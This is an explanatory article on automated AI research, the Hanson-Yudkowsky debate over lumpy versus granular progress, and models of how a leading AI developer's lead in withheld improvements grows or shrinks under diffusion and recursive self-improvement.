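# Automated AI research and the concentration of many small advances in one developer

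## Why small advances were expected to keep AI developers level

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to improve AI by designing, coding and running experiments and judging the results. Until recently, only people did this work. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hand a growing part of it to their own models, which has reopened the old question of whether one developer could pull so far ahead that the others stop mattering. People who study the risks of AI call a world unipolar if a single developer or state dominates it, and multipolar if several of comparable power share it.

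In a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a design that keeps an AI system's values from drifting might be enough protection if there were one main system. With many systems of similar ability, he argued, the same protection would take strong global governance, which he did not expect soon.

Hanson expects many systems because he doubts that AI progress is unusually lumpy. Innovation is lumpy when most of its value comes from a few large breakthroughs, and granular when most of it comes from many small improvements. The main reason he could see to expect one local winner was that AI progress might be unusually lumpy, since a team that made one large breakthrough could jump well ahead of the rest. He says a large literature on innovation finds that most of the value comes from small steps, though he allows exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

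Progress through many small improvements can be fast, although Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, contrasts a few big improvements with "a slow and steady trickle". Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers. He expects this change to be worldwide, partly because of diffusion, the spread of an improvement from the developer that found it to others. An improvement can spread through a published paper, an employee who changes jobs, or a product that a rival takes apart.

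### The 2008 debate

Hanson worked out much of this in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means an AI system's very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to improve them over many rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

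The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and it never became radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users, which a small team cannot match.

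Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the others. They include "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices; "info leaks", which let competitors copy the best; and "cumulative advantage", where past wins help a competitor win again. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information had become leakier. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he said explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

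That loop was the centre of Yudkowsky's case. He compared it to a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(m·t). Human researchers have improved their knowledge and tools for centuries while their brains stayed roughly the same, but an AI system that rewrote its own methods would use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he concluded that the process should either stall, like a program that speeds up its own code once and then can't improve it further, or accelerate rapidly. He thought a smooth middle course would need an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns.

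Hanson was unpersuaded. He replied that dozens of factors usually speed one another up and still produce only ordinary exponential growth, so a real takeoff would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it. The point is still in dispute. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI.

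Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains would stay with one project. In 2008 he argued that AI projects were so different that none could easily use another's code or learned content, and that a system could change itself far more easily than it could sell the change to a differently built one. Hanson replied that most technologies start out in a wide variety of forms and then settle on common ones, after which people share improvements. Hanson's argument has held up better. Most leading AI systems now use variants of one design, a type of neural network called the transformer, and a technique that helps one developer will often help another. If an improvement stays with one developer today, it is more likely because the developer has withheld it than because others couldn't use it.

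Yudkowsky's view depended a good deal on large insights. He held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, meaning a system's most basic design, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. Hanson replied that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. He also saw no sign in AI research of so many large discoveries in quick succession. His 2016 book *Age of Em* again described his opponents' scenario as depending on a large insight. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a small team finds one big innovation in software architecture and its system then advances very rapidly.

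But insight was only one of several sources of sudden change Yudkowsky named. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* also describes cascades, in which one improvement leads to the next. His example was the human brain, which has many design improvements over a chimpanzee's. He guessed, without claiming authority, that one improvement had led to another in our lineage while other primates missed the series. This is close to many small innovations accumulating in a single lineage, without requiring a giant leap.

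Hanson and Yudkowsky differed less over speed than people often suppose. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's position as gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the debate, though, Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to month. He called locality "the real sticking point", meaning whether one project or a whole sector would do the growing. Yudkowsky saw a limit to what Hanson could win on this point, writing that it is much easier to argue that AI systems will keep level with each other than that humans will keep level with them.

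### A test from citations

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence for his side, since centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that one big gain should barely change anyone's estimate of how gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence about earthquakes in general, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky then asked in a podcast what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending.

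Part of Hanson's answer was the citation test in his 2018 post. Scientists cite important papers more than minor ones, so a lumpy field, one that advances by a few giant steps, should have its citations concentrated on fewer papers than other fields do. A paper in *Science* that month reported that fields hardly differ in how concentrated their citations are. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year puts most disciplines on the same roughly lognormal curve, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Hanson inferred that if machine learning were exceptionally lumpy, even if only in the previous five years, its citations should depart from this curve, and he predicted that they would not depart by much. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that by this measure academic progress is not lumpy in any field.

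The test is a fair check on the claim that AI is unusual, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Under a lognormal curve, a few papers receive many times the average number of citations. If machine learning fits that curve, it is as lumpy as other sciences, and concluding that small advances carry most of the value still requires the separate literature on innovation. Within days, Hanson noted that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of the advance, which would make every field look alike however lumpy it was. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

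Readers of Overcoming Bias raised harder problems. One cited algorithmic trading, where firms have strong reasons to keep important progress secret, so citations miss it. Another noted that if AI takes off only after it can improve itself, smooth citations so far show only that it cannot yet do so. A third brought up the first nuclear bomb, for which many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons in a single jump.

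On the whole, the evidence still favours Hanson's starting point. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts found no compelling argument that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) was more likely to jump than progress in technology generally, where large jumps are very rare. AI Impacts treated the question as open.

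### From small steps to level developers

Hanson never wrote his argument out as a list, but one can reconstruct it from his posts:

1. AI progress is granular: most of its value comes from many small improvements.
2. Each developer finds only a small share of those improvements.
3. Improvements spread quickly compared with the rate at which developers find new ones.
4. So no developer gets far ahead.

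The debate over lumpiness focused on the first premise as the point that would change people's conclusions, but the conclusion depends just as much on the second and third premises, and neither follows from the first. Suppose a field makes 1,000 equally small improvements in a year. If ten developers find 100 each and publish them, nobody leads. If one developer finds 900 and keeps them secret, it gains a large lead without making a breakthrough. Lumpy progress can also leave developers level if whoever finds the big idea publishes it immediately.

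Luck matters less when progress comes from many small advances. If two equally good teams each expect to find ten improvements, and each find is independent of the others, chance will typically shift a team's total by about three, or roughly a third. If they expect to find ten thousand, chance will typically shift it by about a hundred, or one per cent. In such a field, a team is unlikely to gain a large lead through luck alone. But a team that finds improvements at twice its rivals' rate should still pull ahead, and its lead becomes more dependable as advances become smaller and more numerous.

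Hanson clearly knew that these were separate conditions. UberTool is a company that withholds a long run of improvements, and his list of factors included lumpiness and leaks separately. His *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) distinguishes very lumpy advances from powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time, and describes both as quite rare.

He defended the second premise most directly in a 2014 Overcoming Bias review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had imagined a single project that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Hanson objected that the project would have to innovate faster than the whole rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. He argued that a feedback loop would not help if it worked nearly as strongly outside the project as inside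 it, and that a project that isolated itself to keep its work secret would give up revenue it could have used to grow.

These are good arguments about a world in which people do the research. To find a small improvement, a researcher starts with a guess, such as that a different schedule for adjusting a neural network during training would save computing time. They write the code, train one small model with the change and one without, and compare the two. Most ideas fail, but if the gain looks real, they try it at a larger scale, and if it holds up there, they add it to the recipe for the company's next model.

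In automated AI research, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on a computer) do the research instead of people. A developer can start thousands of copies, give each a different idea, and set other copies to check the results. The changes that pass these checks go into the next model, which may then be a better researcher. This can begin long before people stop taking part. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term recursive self-improvement whether humans do almost all the work or AI does most of it. Yudkowsky expected the real break to come when an AI could do AI theory, but testing a modest change to a training recipe takes much less ability.

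Automated research casts doubt on the second premise because a developer's share of the improvements need no longer match its share of the world's researchers. It would depend more on how good the developer's agents are and how much computing hardware they can use for experiments. According to Hanson, Engelbart's team failed because it lacked a large community to supply thousands of small insights. A company with enough agents might have something like that community in-house, although copies of one model could easily pursue the same ideas, and they are no substitute for customers. Hanson's 2014 objection still applies. If rivals have equally good agents, everyone speeds up and the shares stay the same. A lead would come from a relative speed-up, in which AI accelerates one developer's research more than its rivals'. A developer could achieve this by keeping the best agents in-house.

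The third premise has two weak points. First, agents do not spread findings by changing employers or talking at conferences, and a company that relies on them can let fewer people know what it has found. Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on secrecy in 2008, when Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult "but hardly unheard-of". Second, even if secrets leak as fast as before, a developer that finds improvements five times as quickly will have found five times as many by the time the first leaks. However, automation may also shorten the delay, because a follower's agents can read a leaked hint, guess the rest and test the guess overnight.

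## When a stock of withheld improvements grows or shrinks

A developer that finds five times as many improvements before the first one leaks is further ahead by one measure but perhaps not by another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, confused the two measures in 2019, noticed the mistake himself and published a correction. His model is simple enough to work through by hand.

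In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued against a view close to Hanson's, that no AI project can get far ahead because it would have to innovate more than the rest of the world combined. He imagined a number of projects that look for ideas, each at its own rate. A project that finds an idea either shares it with everyone or keeps it. Each project can use all the shared ideas plus the ones it has kept.

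Suppose ten projects each find 100 ideas in a year and share them all, while an eleventh finds 50 and shares none. The eleventh can then use 1,050 new ideas and each of the others 1,000, so it leads although it found less than a twentieth of the total. A leader therefore doesn't need to find more ideas than the rest of the world combined, as long as the rest of the world keeps sharing.

Kokotajlo added that if projects with more ideas also find new ones faster, the gap should widen even more quickly. He guessed that at several points in the last 300 years a great power with a thirty-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. If progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, he reasoned, a lead of three to 0.3 years would be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size already, so one of them would only need to keep its lead for a few years. He thought there was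 at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In January 2021, when the forum LessWrong was choosing the best posts of 2019, Kokotajlo asked it to leave his out. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused leads measured in withheld ideas with leads measured in clock time. Commenters had criticised that step many times without spotting the mistake. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, but said the corrected argument supported something close to the opposite conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, still cites the original post for the claim that decisive advantages could emerge from gradual progress.

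### Counting a lead in ideas or in time

An idea lead is the number of improvements that the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Dividing converts one into the other:

clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

The same hundred ideas can be a year's lead over a slow follower and a month's lead over a fast one.

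If two identical developers share nothing and each doubles its stock of ideas every year, because having more ideas helps it find new ones faster, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time does not. A leader with 200 ideas and a follower with 100 will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current stock. The follower's stock always equals the leader's stock τ years earlier, I_F(t) = I_L(t − τ), and τ stays the same however fast the stocks grow. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating along a motorway slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart.

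"Identical" has to cover hardware as well. If both developers keep buying more of it, the follower reaches each stage with more computing power than the leader had there, and gets through it faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates this effect for two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI while their computing hardware keeps doubling every six months. In Gan's illustrative figures, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap in capability would not have changed.

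Most developers share some of their findings, or at least fail to keep them all secret. Kokotajlo gives the example of a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from discoveries that everyone can use. He compared the public discoveries to a strong wind behind two cars, the leader and a follower. When the wind picks up, both cars go faster and the distance between them grows only a little, so the follower covers it in far less time.

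### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 ideas a year become public, the leader privately finds another 10 a year, and the follower finds none. The leader already has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and for now nothing leaks. The follower gains 90 ideas a year, so the leader's clock-time lead is 100/90, or about 1.1 years. The table shows the situation a year later in four cases.

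| What happens | Idea lead | Follower's gain per year | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 110 | 90 | 1.2 years |
| Everything runs ten times faster | 200 | 900 | 2.7 months |
| Only the leader automates, and privately finds 900 a year | 1,000 | 90 | 11 years |
| Both automate, and each privately finds 900 a year | 100 | 990 | 5 weeks |

When everything starts running ten times faster, the leader's 100 private ideas immediately go from being worth thirteen months of public progress to about six weeks. The leader then adds 100 private ideas a year, so after one year its stock has doubled, but its lead in time is still four fifths shorter than before the speed-up. At that rate, it needs nine years to regain its old lead. Kokotajlo judged that keeping a three-year lead through a general speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the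 twentieth century.

The eleven-year lead comes almost entirely from the leader speeding up more than the other developer. If both privately find 900 improvements, the leader keeps only its old lead of 100, whether or not they find the same ones.

The eleven-year figure is also a forecast, and it assumes that the follower never automates. If the follower gets equally good agents a year after the leader did, it starts to gain 990 ideas a year, so the 1,000 ideas it lacks would take it about a year. The lead then shrinks to roughly the delay between the leader's automation and the follower's.

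This affects how to read the gaps that analysts publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 distinguishes a forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach today's frontier, from a backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was where the laggard is now. A clock-time lead is forward-looking, but published figures usually look backward. For example, the research group Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In the case where only the leader automates, the backward-looking gap grows from twelve months to about thirteen in the first year, while the forward-looking gap grows from about one year to eleven, so someone tracking only the backward-looking gap would notice very little.

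If none of the leader's private ideas leak, its lead, measured in years, grows each year by the number of ideas it finds privately divided by the number the follower gains. With 10 private ideas to 90 public ones, the lead grows by about six weeks a year, and with 30 to 70, by about five months. A speed-up that everyone shares changes neither rate. Kokotajlo thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

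### What leaks do to the stock

Real improvements get out. Suppose each one reaches the leader's rivals after some average time, the diffusion delay. A developer that finds 100 private improvements a year and keeps each for six months always holds the last six months' worth, which is 50. In general:

withheld stock = private finds per year × diffusion delay in years

If S is the stock of withheld improvements, p the number found privately each year and D the delay in years before they leak out, the stock changes at a rate of p − S/D per year. It grows when S is less than p × D, because more improvements come in than leak out, and shrinks when S is greater.

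If the leader then automates its research and finds 1,000 improvements a year, with the same six-month delay, the stock climbs from 50 towards 500, reaching about 335 after six months and 440 after a year. At the old pace, finding 500 improvements would have taken five years. The follower still gets each improvement about six months after the leader finds it, so the lead in calendar time is still about six months.

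Kokotajlo's later forecasting follows this pattern. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes the group's scenario AI 2027, in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 while stealing American algorithmic secrets. AI progress accelerates steeply in that scenario, so a lead of the same few months contains more and more improvements.

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at a pace a, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady pace ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, which is the leader's private rate, ν − a, multiplied by the average delay, 1/δ. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, however quickly the leader's advances diffuse.

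In the model, catching up also takes longer than the gap in months suggests. Leaks slow as the gap closes, because less is left to leak, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own work. If the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower draws level after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where δ is the leak rate and a is the follower's own progress, counted in the example as 90 public ideas a year. When the leader holds 500 withheld ideas, the follower is about five and a half months behind but would need about fifteen months to catch up if the leader stopped. At the old pace of 100 private ideas a year, catching up would have taken four and a half months. Increasing private finds tenfold has therefore increased the stock tenfold and the catch-up time a little over threefold.

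If the follower also makes private discoveries, the idea lead settles at the difference between the two developers' rates of private discovery, multiplied by the copying delay. The idea lead grows if that difference rises by a larger factor than the delay falls. If the leader finds improvements ten times as fast and its rivals copy them ten times sooner, the stock stays at 50 and the calendar lead drops to about eighteen days. If everyone speeds up equally and the delay stays the same, the idea lead grows but the calendar lead does not. For both to grow, the leader has to speed up more than its rivals do and keep its discoveries private for nearly as long as before.

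It is still unsettled whether the lead that matters is measured in clock time or in ideas. A commenter on the 2021 review suggested that the power to dominate should depend on the idea lead, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". His model used clock time, but he also assumed that the clock-time lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, which has much the same effect. If that is right, a steady six-month lead becomes more dangerous as more improvements fit into it. Buck and Anders make a similar point in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck guesses that inside access is currently as useful to a safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and warns that two months might contain far more information once AI speeds up research.

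The analysis so far leaves out the feedback in which better AI speeds up research. Sytsma's equation for the technology gap between two economic blocs has a diffusion term like Gan's, but it also allows for this feedback. When the feedback outweighs diffusion, the gap never settles at a steady size.

### Improvements of unequal value

The formula gives every improvement the same value. Efficiency gains usually multiply, so a stock's value depends heavily on the size of each gain. Fifty improvements of 1 per cent make a system about 1.6 times as efficient, and 500 make it about 145 times as efficient. If each improvement is 0.1 per cent, it takes 500 to make the system about 1.6 times as efficient.

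Research suggests that individual efficiency gains are very unequal in size. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the lab MIT FutureTech attributes 91 per cent of the total gain, extrapolated to the computing scale of the largest 2025 models, to two changes. One replaced LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, rebalanced how developers divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Both are scale-dependent, meaning they help more when a developer uses more computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain, and that most software progress might come from better data.

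This counts against Hanson's view, because it makes this part of AI progress look lumpy. It also counts against the view that a leader will win by hoarding small tweaks, since a stock of 500 could be worth less than one change of this kind, and both of these changes became public. However, once a scale-dependent idea is public, the developer with the most hardware gains the most from it.

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that raise capabilities most at scale need the most computing power to find and validate. Agents that test thousands of ideas on small models may therefore accumulate the less valuable kind. If so, the rate at which the leading developer gains value from private improvements depends more on its hardware than on how many agents it runs.

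Kokotajlo's split of 10 per cent private and 90 per cent public was only an example. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the actual split. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, to its training compute (the computation used to train it), its release period and its developer. They defined a developer's secret sauce as how far its models scored above what compute and release period predicted.

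For the best models, compute mattered far more than anything else. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress made each unit of compute about 7.5 times as effective. Compute explained 77 per cent of the top model's score in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. Company-specific techniques mattered much more at lower scores. By the end, the major developers could reach a fixed, modest score with a fiftieth of the compute, and company-specific techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to such savings.

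An even split would favour a leader much more than Kokotajlo's 10 per cent, but the measure is imprecise because a company's effect includes its data and engineering skill as well as its secrets. The method also gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it cannot show whether a stock of withheld improvements grew or leaked away. And the data end before AI agents did much of the research. The study is better evidence about hardware, which a model that counts only ideas leaves out. It suggests that until early 2025, a large software lead would have been hard to turn into a lead at the frontier without the compute to match.

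Some private improvements might not help a rival even if they leaked. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest computing budgets catch up with the frontier, notes that an innovation may suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and the software around its agents. It argues that these developers can still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress does not fall to zero. In the worked example, public ideas alone bring the follower to the leader's present level, but this takes eleven years, and by then the leader has advanced beyond that level.

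### Harder ideas and rediscovery

Ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. A commenter raised this with Kokotajlo, who agreed but had not modelled it. The effect shrinks the leader's lead in number of ideas, because the leader reaches the hard ideas first. It has less effect on the lead measured in time. Suppose the leader puts in ten times the follower's research effort for a year. At its own pace, the follower would then need nine more years to reach the point the leader has reached, whether the gap is 8,000 ideas or 80. This assumes that both face the same difficulties and learn nothing from each other. In practice the follower often has an easier time, if only because it knows that something works.

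How much the extra effort improves software depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A leader with ten times the follower's cumulative effort has software 10^r times as efficient: about 3 times at r = 0.5, 10 times at r = 1 and 32 times at r = 1.5. Nobody knows r well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. It also points out that ideas spill over from other fields and from universities into companies, so a company's own effort is a poor measure of what produced its gains.

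Rivals can also find a withheld idea for themselves, a possibility included in Kokotajlo's 2021 model. For example, Buck and Anders say that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. MIT FutureTech credits that result and one other change with nearly all the gains at scale.

Rediscovery shrinks the stock of withheld improvements faster when the follower does more research. Suppose 2,000 improvements can be found at any time, and the follower finds 200 of them a year at random. Each withheld improvement then has about a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered in a year, which shortens a six-month diffusion delay by about a week. If the follower automates its research and finds 2,000 a year, the delay falls to four months. Rediscovery could be faster still if rivals' agents, trained on similar data, tend to try the same things. The follower may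 not need to find the same small improvements, since different ones of equal value would close the gap just as well.

### A delay that shortens

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. He reasoned that people would behave much as they do now, working in companies and governments on more or less the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Another commenter on the 2021 review argued that if the ability to keep secrets stays constant while ideas arrive faster, hoarding gets easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of clock-time leads.

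Whether the stock grows or shrinks depends on which part of a rival's delay gets shorter. A rival must first learn that an improvement exists and then copy it. Agents can greatly speed up the copying, but they can do less to uncover what the leader hides. Suppose a six-month delay consists of three months hidden and three months of copying, and copying becomes ten times faster. The delay falls to 3.3 months, and a leader making 1,000 private finds a year holds 275 instead of 500. That is still more than five times the 50 it held before it automated. In a model of AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise finds that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

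The leader largely determines how much of its progress stays hidden by choosing what to release. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the steps in between. To prevent this, a leader has to keep its best research models in-house or stop competitors from using them for AI research. Even a model that the follower can only query passes on some of the leader's progress, because the follower can distil it by training its own model on the answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason to slow American developers down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

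For now, competition limits how long developers withhold improvements. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could wait that long today. They expect the pressure to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead because its AI systems are speeding up its research, since it could then sell weaker products and keep its strongest models for itself. The delay would then lengthen while improvements came faster. If a leader making 1,000 private improvements a year lengthened its delay from six months to nine, it would hold 750 unreleased improvements instead of 500.

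## What growth models imply for a leader and a follower

A developer that builds its improvements into the agents that search for the next ones will find them at a changing rate, because better agents speed up the search and the search slows as the easy improvements run out. Economists have long had growth equations for these opposing effects, and since 2025 several groups have applied these equations to AI. Most have studied how fast AI as a whole would progress, but the equations also show how far apart two developers end up.

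Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone, while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. "Software" here covers everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Their argument requires only that ordinary improvements keep feeding back into research, not a sudden jump in ability, so it applies even if Hanson is right that progress comes in many small advances.

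### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson start with one imaginary AI researcher that writes a paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers the software runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over one month and so on, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

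The returns to software research, r, are defined by S = E^r, where E is all the research effort spent so far and S is the level of software. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice the effort of the last, but the research workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Even when it is slowing, progress can stay fast for a while. If automation has already cut the doubling time to one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year at r = 0.7. At r = 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

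Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from fields with good public records. Their central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. They put most weight on image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Counting other kinds of software progress, they guessed that r is currently between 1 and 4. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing quickly, which may explain some of those gains.

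Newer work has not settled whether r is above or below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that today's loop, with people still in it, would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they think the figure has been rising.

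### Starting speed and room to grow

Whether progress accelerates is only part of what matters to a follower. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model three quantities:

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
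- **The returns to software research, r,** determine whether progress then accelerates. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software** is how far efficiency can improve before no better software exists for the same hardware. They guess between six and sixteen factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. As software nears the limit, r falls towards zero.

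From these ranges, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. They also estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it fits in more than ten.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r through a chain of adjustments. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because cheaper training also allows more capable models. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools around the model. Next they cut it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware opens up, and to 1.2 because the field will have used up more of its good ideas by 2030. Reducing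 the estimate by a fifth at any step would push r below 1. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting the specific numbers.

### Two developers, three months apart

Suppose two identical developers automate all their research, one of them three months after the other but from the same starting level. Nothing leaks between them, and agents never duplicate one another's work. Each developer's research effort is proportional to how good its software is, so dE/dt = S. Combining this with S = E^r, and choosing the unit of time so that software starts out growing at a rate of 100 per cent a year, gives:

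dS/dt = S^(2 − 1/r), starting at S = 1

The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Returns to research | When the follower starts | After 1 year | After 1.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1.31 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| r = 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.10 |

In every row and at every date, the follower is exactly where the leader was three months before, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the slip road. The ratio between them is the factor by which software improves in three months, so it grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows. With r = 2, the equation reaches infinity after two years, which is why the last column stops at 1.8.

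The starting speed matters at least as much as r. Growth of 100 per cent a year is slow for this field, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Their median speed-up of 8 would cut the doubling time to about eleven days. Software would then double eight times in three months, so a leader with a three-month lead would have software about 250 times as good as the follower's, even if r were exactly 1.

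With all of Davidson and Houlden's median values in their formula, including the limit on software, the gap between leader and follower widens and then narrows. Four or five months after the leader starts, its software is more than 500 times as good as the follower's. After a year it is about nine times as good, and after eighteen months two and a half times. By then r has fallen well below 1 for both developers, and each new doubling takes months. Davidson and Houlden measure how good software is by the number of equally able copies that the same chips could run, so a 500-fold gap need not mean a 500-fold gap in what the two systems can do.

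In this median case, the leader's large advantage lasts for less than a year. A three-month head start is enough if the leader can do something decisive while that advantage lasts, but otherwise the follower ends up close behind.

### What the feedback time changes

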